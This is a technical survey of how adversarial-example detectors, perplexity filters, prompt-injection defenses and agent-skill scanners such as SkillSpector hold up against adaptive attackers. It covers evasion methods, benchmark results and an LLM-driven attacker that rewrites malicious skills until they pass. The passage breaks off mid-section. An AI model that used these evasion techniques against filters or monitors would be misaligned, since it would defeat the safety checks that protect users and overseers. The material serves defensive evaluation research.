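distortion = √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

Each xᵢ is a brightness value between 0 and 1. Most of the experiments used two collections of small pictures, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains 28 × 28 grayscale pictures of handwritten digits, and changing every pixel by 0.05 gives a distortion of 1.4. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 color pictures of animals and vehicles. Changing every color value by one level out of 255, which nobody would notice, gives a distortion of about 0.22.

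Researchers can report only the smallest distortion they found. The true minimum may be lower, so the reported figures can make a defense look stronger than it is.

### Ten detectors defeated

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Their basic attack looks for the picture x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared distortion. The second, ℓ, is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier's output moves towards the wrong label the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between the two. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, then change all the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the total fastest. Gradient descent repeats this step many times.

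To evade a detector as well, Carlini and Wagner included its score in the attacker's objective. For one detector, they simply added a second penalty that applied whenever a picture looked too suspicious:

‖x′ − x‖² + c·(ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′))

For several other detectors, they treated "adversarial" as an extra label the system could give and searched for a picture that would get the label they wanted instead. The search reduced both the distortion and how strongly the detector flagged the picture. The table shows the average distortion for four of the detectors.

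| What the detector examines | Pictures | Distortion without detector | Distortion with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture, using a second network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| The classifier's inner layers, using a second network | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Similarity to training pictures in the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Agreement between randomised versions of the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

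The first detector caught 98% of static attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded every time. On MNIST, people could begin to notice the changes at distortions near 3.8. On CIFAR-10, the altered images looked the same as the originals for every detector.

A detector based on principal component analysis, which describes pictures by their main patterns of variation, separated altered MNIST digits from natural ones very well. But it relied on a quirk of the dataset. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the picture, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had changed those pixels slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border alone. The detector found no difference between altered and natural pictures on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no such border.

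The detector that compares randomised versions of the classifier held up best. It switches off random parts of the network on each run and flags a picture if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because their search handled the scale of the detector's score badly, and the detector still caught 60% of the pictures. They then rewrote the objective to fool many randomised versions at once, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times as much distortion as an attack on an unprotected classifier, though the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector of the ten that was not completely broken.

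Keeping the detector's details secret added little protection. In one transfer attack, images made to fool a substitute system trained on different pictures also fooled the real system 98% of the time. Their average distortion was 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither system had a detector.

### How feature squeezing works

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes a system built from simple picture filters, on the principle that several weak detectors might be strong together. One filter reduces the number of colors, which removes small changes spread over many pixels. Another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbors, which removes large changes to a few pixels. A natural picture should get much the same answer before and after filtering, while an adversarial one may lose its wrong label.

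The classifier gives a probability for each label. The detector adds up the differences between these probabilities for the original and the squeezed copy to get a score from 0 to 2. Suppose a classifier has two labels, and squeezing a picture lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.2 and raises that of "cat" from 0.1 to 0.8. Each probability changes by 0.7, so the score is 1.4. With several filters, the detector uses the highest score and compares it with a threshold. The designers choose the filters and the rule for combining them, and set the threshold so that no more than 5% of a sample of natural pictures exceed it.

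In tests with eleven kinds of static attack, feature squeezing detected 98% of the successful attacks on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10, with false alarm rates of 4% and 5%.

### Attacking the combination

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested an early version of feature squeezing and two other combined defenses. Their attacker had white-box access and tried to alter up to 100 pictures from each collection. For feature squeezing, a picture counted as a success only if the classifier got it wrong and the score stayed below the threshold. Every attack succeeded, with these average distortions:

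| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Color reduction alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, with the detector's threshold | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, attackers needed 23% more distortion to fool the combination than to fool color reduction alone. MNIST suits this defense unusually well because its digits are nearly black and white and have large areas of even color, so squeezing barely changes an unmanipulated digit.

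On CIFAR-10, fooling the combination apparently took less distortion than fooling color reduction alone. This is odd because a picture that passes the combined check gets nearly the same answer with and without color reduction. If that answer is wrong, the picture will usually defeat color reduction alone as well. The most likely explanation is that the search against color reduction missed some smaller changes. Rounding the colors hides the effect of small pixel changes, so He and colleagues had to restart the search from random points and keep the best result. The figure of 0.945 therefore probably overstates the strength of color reduction.

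The detector also scored the attack pictures as less suspicious than the natural ones, with averages of 0.168 and 0.225 on CIFAR-10. A threshold strict enough to stop a typical attack would also have blocked many natural pictures.

The second combined defense had one classifier for all ten digits and 20 specialists that each handled only some of them. It was meant to become less confident when its members disagreed. He et al. found pictures that made all the relevant members confidently agree on a wrong digit, with 6% more distortion than was needed to fool a single classifier.

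### The reply from feature squeezing's designers

In a later version of their paper, Xu and colleagues tested the attack by He and colleagues on their own MNIST classifier with a much stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 68% when any wrong label would do, and to 44% or 24% when the attacker wanted a particular label. Many of the altered digits were hard to recognise. When Xu and colleagues capped the change to any one pixel at 0.3, the success rate was 1% or less.

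That last figure is weak evidence of how the detector would do against an attacker who plans for the limit. The attack searched for pictures without that limit, and Xu and colleagues reduced its changes afterwards to fit. An adaptive attack would have searched within the limit from the start. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks with stronger settings easily got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

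Xu and colleagues also tried varying the color filter at random. This reduced the attacker's success rate from 68% to 17%, but it rose to about 47% when the attacker prepared for three versions of the filter at once. These attacks again had no limit on distortion, and many of the pictures looked suspicious.

### Three unrelated detectors

Because feature squeezing combines similar filters, Warren He and colleagues also combined three detectors from different research groups. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated each of the three separately. One detector examined the picture itself, another examined the classifier's inner layers, and the third measured how similar the picture was to training pictures in the last hidden layer. The system rejected a picture if any of the three flagged it.

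To evade all three detectors, the attacker included the highest of their scores in the objective, so the search always targeted the detector that scored the image as most suspicious. The average distortion on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, an increase of about 60%. But that is still less distortion than changing every color value by one level out of 255 would cause.

He and colleagues then made attacks against one detector at a time and checked how often the same pictures fooled the others:

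| Attack made for | Fooled the picture detector | Fooled the inner-layer detector | Fooled the similarity detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Similarity detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The similarity detector was the weakest. An attacker who beat either of the others nearly always beat it too, but one who beat the similarity detector beat the others much less often. The attacker who made these pictures ignored two of the three detectors, so the lower figures do not mean that the combination would stop someone who knew about all three. The overlap means that the detectors' misses were not independent, which matters when estimating how often all three fail together.

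### Many weak defenses

In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) agreed that small groups of weak defenses are easy to beat, but argued that large and varied groups are not. Their system, Athena, trains many copies of a classifier, each on pictures altered in a different way, such as by rotation, compression or added noise, and combines their answers by voting or averaging. It aims to label attacked pictures correctly instead of rejecting them. They built 72 weak defenses for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 labels.

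Larger groups did better against static attacks. In one test, the worst group's error rate fell from 50% to 26% as the researchers added members. Athena also made fewer errors than two established defenses in most static tests.

In a white-box test, the attacker altered each picture to fool one member after another until enough of them were wrong. With a tight limit on the changes, 7% of the pictures fooled a majority vote of the 22 members. With the loosest limit, 72% did. Each of those pictures took 34 seconds to make, about 170 times as long as a static attack takes, and Meng and colleagues point out that they were visibly distorted. In a similar test on MNIST, a separate detector caught 90% of the altered pictures.

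That detector came from code by one of the researchers whose methods Carlini and Wagner had defeated three years earlier, and the attacker in this test did not try to evade it. The attack also used a fast one-step method to fool each member. Carlini and Wagner had warned against relying on this method alone, because many detectors that stop it fail against stronger attacks.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, examined which parts of the 72-member design made it robust. Some members alter a picture in ways that can be undone, such as shifting or rotating it. An attacker can fool one of these members, then reverse the alteration to get a picture to submit. On average, such attacks on a single member cut the whole group's accuracy to 33%. Members with irreversible alterations, such as compression, resisted attack better, but a group made up of them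 still got only about half of the attacked pictures right. Adding more of them made little difference.

Even the advantage of irreversible alterations is uncertain, because Liao and colleagues tested the members that use them only with attacks transferred from other models. They had no direct way to carry changes back through the alterations. A better attack might have reduced the difference.

A more recent defense combines a classifier's internal responses to noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that its randomness and its method of combining answers hid the information that gradient descent needs. Standard adaptive techniques got around this and cut accuracy on attacked pictures from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures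 correct an earlier version of the evaluation, in which a bug allowed changes ten times too large.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting attacked pictures is closely linked to labelling them correctly. Researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier. A detector is robust for a picture x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. One can turn such a detector into a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within ε/2.

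The new classifier first runs the detector on the altered picture x′. If the detector accepts x′, the classifier uses its label. Otherwise, it searches all pictures within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search can't come up empty, because the original x is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any picture z that it finds must also be close to x:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

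Since the detector never accepts a picture within ε of x with a wrong label, the label of z must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

Searching every picture within ε/2 would take far too much computation for a neural network, so the proof doesn't rule out that a good detector could exist that nobody can turn into a practical classifier. Tramèr replies that no one knows how to make classifiers more robust by spending more computation on each picture, and that the main limit seems to be the amount of training data, which the construction does not increase. A claim of robust detection therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim of robust classification at half the distance.

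Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. In 12 cases, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any then known. One detector's figures implied 75% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 papers included no adaptive attacks. Another paper included them, on MNIST, and reported good results at a distance of 8.9. That distance is larger than the average gap between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could replace a 3 with an 8.

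The theorem doesn't apply directly to spam filters or firewalls. It compares a classifier that can reject inputs with one that can't, and it assumes the attacker can only move an input a limited distance. A spammer can change a message as much as they like, provided it still sells the product.

### Image detection in 2026

Carlini and Wagner, and later He and colleagues, defeated detectors that are now mainly of historical interest, but their method of attack still works. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four standard detectors by including each one's score in the attacker's objective. Between 97% and 100% of the pictures that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. The tests used three collections of pictures and limited the change in each color value to 8 levels out of 255.

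Their own detector is a second classifier, called a verifier, trained on attacks designed to fool both it and the original classifier. The system rejects a picture when the verifier assigns too low a probability to the original classifier's label. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, adaptive attacks under the same limit evaded the system 51% to 57% of the time. Two attack methods absent from the verifier's training did no better than the one used in training.

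A different attack, which limited total distortion to 3.0 instead of limiting each color value, got past the verifier about 95% of the time on the two collections of small pictures but only 38% of the time on the third, which has larger pictures. The size of the allowed change may explain part of these results. Changing every value in a 32 × 32 color picture by 8 levels gives a distortion of only about 1.7, so this attack could make much larger changes. In the larger pictures, the total of 3.0 is spread over more pixels.

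Training on adaptive attacks accounted for nearly all of the verifier's advantage. In one CIFAR-10 test, leaving it out raised the share of attacks that got through from 54% to almost 100%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also made the training attacks harder by using patterns of network activity that distinguish natural pictures from altered ones. These patterns improved the verifier's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures but raised the share of attacks that got through from 51% to 57%.

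## Filters for jailbreaks, prompt injection and agent skills

An attacker can change every pixel of a picture by an amount too small to see, but can't change words that way, so programs that attack language models have to search through possible strings of text. The first effective programs produced gibberish, which was easy for defenders to detect, and some published filters still look for it.

### Perplexity filters

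One of the best-known search programs, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), takes a request that a model would refuse and adds a short nonsensical string that makes the model comply. Defenders can measure how odd such a string is with another language model, which gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text x with n tokens is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

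If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish can score in the thousands. A perplexity filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a set threshold, so it resembles a hand-weighted detector with one signal.

Because perplexity is an average, a long normal message can hide a short odd string. If 100 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 come before 20 nonsense tokens with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole message has a perplexity of only about 50. Some filters therefore divide the text into short windows, often of ten tokens, and use the highest perplexity of any window.

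In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both versions on GCG attacks against five small models. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filters let all of those requests through and flagged them only when an attack string was added. The whole-text filter missed at most 1% of the attacks and the windowed filter missed none, but they also flagged an average of 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, respectively.

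Jain and colleagues then simulated an attacker with full knowledge of the filter by adding perplexity to the search's objective, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with image detectors' scores. With a small weight on perplexity, nearly all the attacks passed the whole-text filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With more weight, the strings stopped working as jailbreaks. Shortening the strings from 20 tokens to 10 raised the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. The researchers concluded that the filter worked even against an attacker with white-box access, at least until someone found a better way to search for text.

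### NVIDIA's default thresholds

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's software library for adding safety checks to language-model applications. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two rules based on perplexity and how the company chose their thresholds.

One rule measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of an input and blocks the input if either exceeds 1845.65. NVIDIA set this threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among 50 prompts made with GCG. It reports that the rule detects 49 of the 50, but this result follows from the choice of threshold and is little evidence of how well the rule detects new attacks. The false alarm rate of 0.04% is more informative because it comes from a separate collection of harmless prompts.

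The other rule divides an input's length by its perplexity and blocks the input if the result is above 89.79. Long, fluent inputs score highest, so it catches almost the opposite kind of text. Jailbreaks that set up an elaborate story are often long and fluent, but so are many harmless documents. The threshold is the average score of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's collection. A few very high scores pulled that average up, and half of the jailbreaks scored below 47.32, so the rule detects only 31% of them. Its false alarm rate is 7.4%. If ten of 10,000 requests were attacks, it would catch about three and raise about 740 false alarms.

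An attacker can also get under this threshold by shortening the input. An input with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 100, and cutting the length to 1,700 at the same perplexity lowers the score to 85. Both rules calculate perplexity with GPT-2 Large, which anyone can download, so attackers can work out their exact scores without querying the filter.

NVIDIA warns that both rules raise many more false alarms on code and on languages other than English. If the detector is unavailable, the software lets every request through and logs the failure, but the application receives no error.

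### Attacks that read like ordinary text

Attack programs soon began producing readable text. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or banking software. The attacker had white-box access to both the agent and the defense, and hid instructions for a harmful action in text that a tool returned, such as a product review. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the action. The researchers used 100 test cases and two agents, built on the small models Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B.

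Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense. Without a defense, static attacks succeeded in 56% of cases against the first agent and only 9% against the second. In a test with only static attacks, the second agent would have seemed to need little protection.

The perplexity filter caught 65% of the strings made with GCG but only 1% of those from a program that builds a string one readable token at a time. The attacks' success rate against this filter rose from 24% to 76% on the first agent and from 22% to 61% on the second. The filter scored the whole text at once, and Jain and colleagues had already found that kind easier to evade, so the result alone doesn't show that windowed filters fail.

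*LatentBreak* (2025) describes an attack that replaces words in a harmful request with others that preserve its meaning, rather than adding a string. In tests on 13 models, a filter with ten-token windows cut the success of four earlier attacks to almost zero, but the new attack kept a substantial part of its success on all the open-source models.

*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found that even strings added to a request can have a perplexity in the range of ordinary instructions. Filters tuned to catch gibberish were not enough to stop them, although scoring only the added part might help. A filter that judged the harmfulness of the model's answer blocked between 52% and 56% of attacks, whichever of three methods produced the string. Attackers can freely change the style of a request, but they still want a harmful answer, which is what this filter checks for.

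People were writing fluent jailbreaks long before programs could. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and ran them against six downloadable models. A perplexity filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. The attacks were static, and the people who wrote them didn't need to adapt them to a filter that looks for odd text.

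The study reports this as zero detections in 3,000 records, but the records repeat the same 100 prompts for every model and threshold. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any filter, so many of the prompts were poor attacks. On another model, Phi-4, the attack success rate fell from 24% without a defense to 11% with the perplexity filter. The filter flagged no prompts, so random variation or some other difference between the runs must have caused that drop. Small differences between defenses in this study therefore mean little.

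Pratap and colleagues also tested a monitor that keeps a running score for a whole conversation:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is positive if turn i looks more like part of an attack than part of a harmless conversation, and negative if the reverse is true. The monitor stops the conversation when G reaches a threshold. In theory, this rule is the best possible for detecting a change quickly, provided that turns score above zero on average once an attack has begun. Each test attack split a harmful request into four innocent-looking turns. On average, 42% of the conversations ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of those. It missed the rest because most turns supplied too little evidence to add up.

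### Twelve defenses and four ways to attack them

Nasr and colleagues released the largest study of this kind in October 2025, and it later appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The study covers twelve defenses of four types:

- Prompting defenses add instructions or markers that tell the model which text to trust.
- Training defenses retrain the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters use a separate model to judge whether a text is an attack.
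- Secret-knowledge defenses run a hidden test and check whether the text changes the result.

Only the filters work like the detectors described so far, with a score and a threshold. Three of the four are language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text, and the fourth is a proprietary Google product. The study therefore tests whether a detector that can learn much subtler signals resists attacks better, but it doesn't test hand-set weights themselves.

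In all the attacks, the attacker repeats a loop of proposing texts, scoring how well they work, and using the best to write new ones. The study used four versions of this loop. The first follows gradients, like the attacks on image classifiers, but it is unreliable with text and the researchers used it on only one defense. The second uses reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes attacks and is retrained on the results. The researchers also gave this model the methods section of the paper describing the defense.

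In the third version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, and a second model grades each result from 1 to 10. The grades show which failed attempts came close, which a plain record of success or failure would not. They can also give an attacker a rough score based on the system's visible behavior, even if the system doesn't return a score. In the tests of filters, however, the attacker also saw the filter's own confidence score, which a real service might hide.

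The fourth version relied on more than 500 people, who competed online for $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt but did not know whether a defense was running.

### What the adaptive attacks achieved

The table shows results for the third method, the automated search, on 80 prompt-injection scenarios with two models. The static attack was a standard template from the benchmark. The adaptive attack succeeded on a scenario if it found a working text within 800 tries. The third column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed with each defense in place.

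| Defense | Type | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
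| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard was the most resistant filter. It stopped every static attack on the Gemini agent, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 71% of scenarios. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard interfered much less with ordinary tasks but provided almost no protection against either kind of attack.

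The static attack template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. A developer who tested a new filter against it on that model would measure an attack success rate of zero even if the filter did nothing.

When the search succeeded against the four filters on the Gemini agent, it took a median of 21 to 46 tries, depending on the filter. Lowd and Meek needed thousands of probes to find the best words for getting past a spam filter, but their attacker saw only the filter's verdicts and was also trying to make as few changes as possible.

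Defenses based on training did no better. The search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, from a reported 2% to 96%. Reinforcement learning defeated two other trained models, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, in every case. It also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a prompting defense that uses an optimised instruction. The last defense, Data Sentinel, hides a secret key in its test and reportedly missed almost no attacks, but the same method bypassed it every time.

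Nasr and colleagues say that many texts that passed the filters did not look harmful. One presented deleting a file as a routine step required by company policy. The same message could be a genuine instruction in another office. A filter that checks only the message can't distinguish the two, so a stricter threshold would also block many real instructions.

Zhan and colleagues had seen learned filters fail in a similar way. Their trained classifier detected 61% of the original attacks but only 1% or 10% of the adaptive ones, depending on the agent. At each step, the attack program alternated between getting the agent to act and getting the classifier to label the text harmless.

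The human attackers did better than the search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The people had an advantage, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

Often, only a tiny share of attempts succeeded. In one scenario, 0.4% of the contestants' submissions succeeded against MELON on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at that rate, someone who made 500 attempts would have about an 87% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

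The researchers gave these attacks a generous budget and chose the method they thought most likely to work on each defense. They did not try to measure what an ordinary attacker would achieve. The models are also more than a year old, but newer models can help attackers as well as defenders.

The study left out defenses that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because injected instructions can't change such a plan in most of the chosen scenarios. A related approach uses controls outside the model to limit what the agent may do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such system, Progent, which checks an agent's tool use against a policy. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time on average, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. But the adaptive attack used a single handwritten template,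 which is a much weaker test than an automated search or a contest.

### How SkillSpector adds up its findings

Agents can also load skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular job. Anyone can publish a skill on a public marketplace. A malicious skill may be more dangerous than a malicious web page because agents are supposed to follow a skill's instructions.

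NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* is an open-source scanner that checks a skill before a user installs it. Its fixed rules look for things such as suspicious phrases, dangerous commands and data flowing from a password file to the internet. Optional checks use a language model to compare what a skill claims to do with what it does. Each finding adds 50 points if its severity is critical, 25 if high, 10 if medium and 5 if low. If the package contains an executable script, the scanner multiplies the total by 1.3.

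With F as the set of findings, w as the points for each severity, and α as 1.3 for a package with a script and 1 otherwise, the score is

score = min(100, ⌊α Σ w(f)⌋), summed over every finding f in F

The brackets mean that the scanner rounds down. The table shows some examples:

| Findings | Score without a script | Score with a script |
|---|---|---|
| One medium, one low | 15 | 19 |
| Two medium | 20 | 26 |
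| One high | 25 | 32 |
| One critical, or two high | 50 | 65 |

NVIDIA labels scores up to 20 "SAFE", recommends caution from 21 to 50, and advises against installing anything higher. Kaiser and Dhar (2026), in *PRETEXT*, counted a skill as evading the scanner if it scored below 20. A skill package that contains a script and has one medium and one low finding scores 15 × 1.3 = 19.5, which the scanner rounds down to 19, so the skill passes.

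The multiplier never changes the decision at this threshold, because all totals before the multiplier are multiples of 5. A total of 15 stays below 20 with or without a script, and a total of 20 flags the skill in both cases. The difference between high and critical findings doesn't matter either, because a single finding at either level is enough to flag the skill. As with the invented chatbot filter and the Core Rule Set at its default threshold, much of the detail in the weights has no effect.

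The weights matter more for NVIDIA's advice not to install a skill. A single critical finding scores 50 in a skill without a script, which leads only to a caution, but 65 in a skill with one, which is enough for that advice. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* gives a simpler rule for skills awaiting publication. Whatever the total score, any critical or high finding should block the release until someone fixes it or formally accepts the risk. NVIDIA also scans skills with SkillSpector before adding them to its own catalog.

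### An attacker that learns from fired rules

PRETEXT is a program that uses a language model to write malicious skills and revise them until they pass SkillSpector. It had all of the scanner's rules, the instructions for the scanner's language model, and the script multiplier, but not the other weights, the threshold or a skill's score. After each failure, it was also told which rules had fired. Kaiser and Dhar call this a white-box attack, but in this report's terms it is closer to a gray-box attack.

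The missing weights hardly mattered, because the names of the fired rules were enough to guide each revision.

In each run, the attacker had up to three attempts to get a skill containing one of twelve kinds of attack past the scanner. These ranged from stealing data to giving an agent a false memory. If the skill passed, a second language model, acting as the victim, received it along with an ordinary task. The run succeeded only if the victim carried out the malicious instructions and still completed the ordinary task. After every round of twelve runs, the attacker wrote down what had worked and used those notes in the next round.

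The researchers repeated this process five times with each of three models, and the scanner stayed the same throughout. After ten rounds, the average success rate was 63.2% with GLM-5.1, 70.5% with gpt-oss-120b and 96.7% with a version of Qwen3. Each figure comes from about 60 runs in the last round.

Kaiser and Dhar attribute the differences to how well each model had been safety-trained to act as a detector. But each model also served as the victim, so a lower attack success rate could mean that the scanner caught more skills or that the victim refused more instructions. The gpt-oss figure also excludes the 10% of runs in which the scanner timed out.

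### Whether the weights or the signals failed

To find out how much the fixed rules contributed, Kaiser and Dhar rescanned 178 skills from the final round with the language model turned off. The fixed rules flagged only ten (5.6%), and the average score was 2.9. NVIDIA says these rules catch most issues, which may be true of skills whose authors never tested them against the scanner.

The attacker mostly wrote the malicious behavior in ordinary prose instead of code, and presented it as part of the skill's stated purpose. Rules that look for dangerous code had nothing to match, so better weights alone would not have stopped these attacks. A lower threshold might have caught the few skills with minor findings, but it would also have flagged more harmless skills.

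The language model was supposed to catch what the fixed rules missed by assessing intent. However, it reads each file separately, so it can miss a plan that is clear only when the files are read together. SkillSpector then uses a language model again to remove findings that seem mistaken. This step can only lower the score, so an attacker who makes a real finding look like a false alarm removes all the points that finding added.

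The attacker did find one signal extremely hard to disguise. In its notes from the tests with GLM-5.1, it recorded this difficulty with skills that read secret values and sent them elsewhere, whatever purpose it gave them. An attacker who wants to steal data can't easily do without that step, just as the attacker in the invented example could not give up the forbidden request. This may partly explain why GLM-5.1 had the lowest success rate.

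Another scanner had both weak signals and weak weights. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) combined five checks in a weighted sum with a threshold of 25. They set the weights by hand instead of fitting them because they had only 266 malicious skills, all of their own making, and because a reviewer can easily read a weighted sum. The scanner detected 26 of 28 static attacks that stole data, but only 5 of 12 prompt injections and none of 11 attacks that damaged the user's computer.

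The attacks that damaged computers used the same commands as legitimate cleanup programs. They triggered none of the five checks, so no set of weights could have detected them. The weights can cause the detector to miss other attacks. The five checks can add at most 15, 20, 30, 15 and 10 points, so only the third, which follows data from its source to its destination, can reach the threshold of 25 alone. An attack that triggers just one of the others will pass, however strong the signal. Reweighting could fix this, at the risk of more false alarms. Chen, Ji and colleagues examined the highest-scoring skills in a public collection of 138,133 and found that most were legitimate security tools.

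### Who decided that an attack had worked

PRETEXT's success rates depend on whether a skill evaded the scanner, which SkillSpector's score determines, and whether the victim carried out the attack, which GLM-5.1 judged. GLM-5.1 also wrote the malicious skills, but it did the judging in a separate run, without access to the attacker's notes or the skill. It compared the victim's answer with a fixed criterion and with the attacker's description of what the skill was meant to do.

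Kaiser and Dhar consider this judge reliable, but they do not report comparing its decisions with human ones. A model might overrate the success of attacks that it described itself. Nasr and colleagues warn that automatic judges can be fooled, and checked their own successful attacks by hand. The victim in the PRETEXT tests also had no real tools. Its instructions described an imaginary computer, and it replied in text, so some attacks that succeeded might have failed on a working agent.

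### A scanner that learns

In a second set of tests, the scanner could also adapt. SkillSpector's rules stayed the same, but an extra language model added findings based on lessons from earlier mistakes. After each round, it wrote new lessons about the malicious skills that had been missed and narrowed the lessons that had caused harmless skills to be flagged. The attacker couldn't see these lessons. The researchers paired each malicious skill with a harmless one on the same subject, so that flagging everything would produce false alarms.

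PRETEXT still succeeded in up to 77% of runs. The table shows the scanner's results in the sixth and last round. In the "informed" tests, each side knew that the other was adapting.

| Model and test | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, not informed | 25% | 40% |
| Qwen3, informed | 22% | 30% |
| GLM-5.1, not informed | 48% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1, informed | 48% | 18% |
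| gpt-oss, not informed | 41% | 62% |
| gpt-oss, informed | 53% | 50% |

In three of the six cases, the SkillSpector scanner flagged harmless skills more often than malicious ones. The attacker could revise a malicious skill after seeing which rules it had triggered, but nobody revised the harmless skills to avoid false alarms.

The gpt-oss scanner's lessons remained broad. Some would have flagged any skill that read configuration data and sent it over a network without asking the user, which many monitoring tools do. The GLM-5.1 scanner narrowed a similar lesson after it flagged a harmless skill just for mentioning a type of file that often contains passwords. The narrower lesson was to look for skills that both read the secret values and sent them elsewhere, the pattern that the attacker had found hardest to hide.

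Even the GLM-5.1 scanner had a false alarm rate of at least 18%. In a marketplace with 98,000 harmless skills, that would mean more than 17,000 false alarms. An earlier study cited by Kaiser and Dhar confirmed only 157 malicious skills in a collection of about that size. The false alarm rate would probably be lower in a real marketplace, because the harmless skills in the test covered the same subjects as the attacks. The researchers measured false alarms only for the learning scanner, so it is unclear how many came from its new lessons and how many from SkillSpector itself.

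## When the miss rates of several checks can be multiplied

Few services rely on a single check. SkillSpector backs up its fixed rules with a language model, and a company may inspect the same attack with a mail filter, a firewall and antivirus software. Each check that an attack must pass is a layer. The usual argument for layers is that their miss rates multiply. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, the second should catch 90% of what the first missed, leaving only 1% of attacks that pass both. A third such check should reduce this to 0.1%.

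Miss rates can be multiplied only if the checks miss attacks independently. An attack that gets past the first check must be no more likely than any other attack to get past the second. Otherwise, the joint miss rate, the share of attacks that every check misses, can be many times higher than the product.

### The formula and its correction

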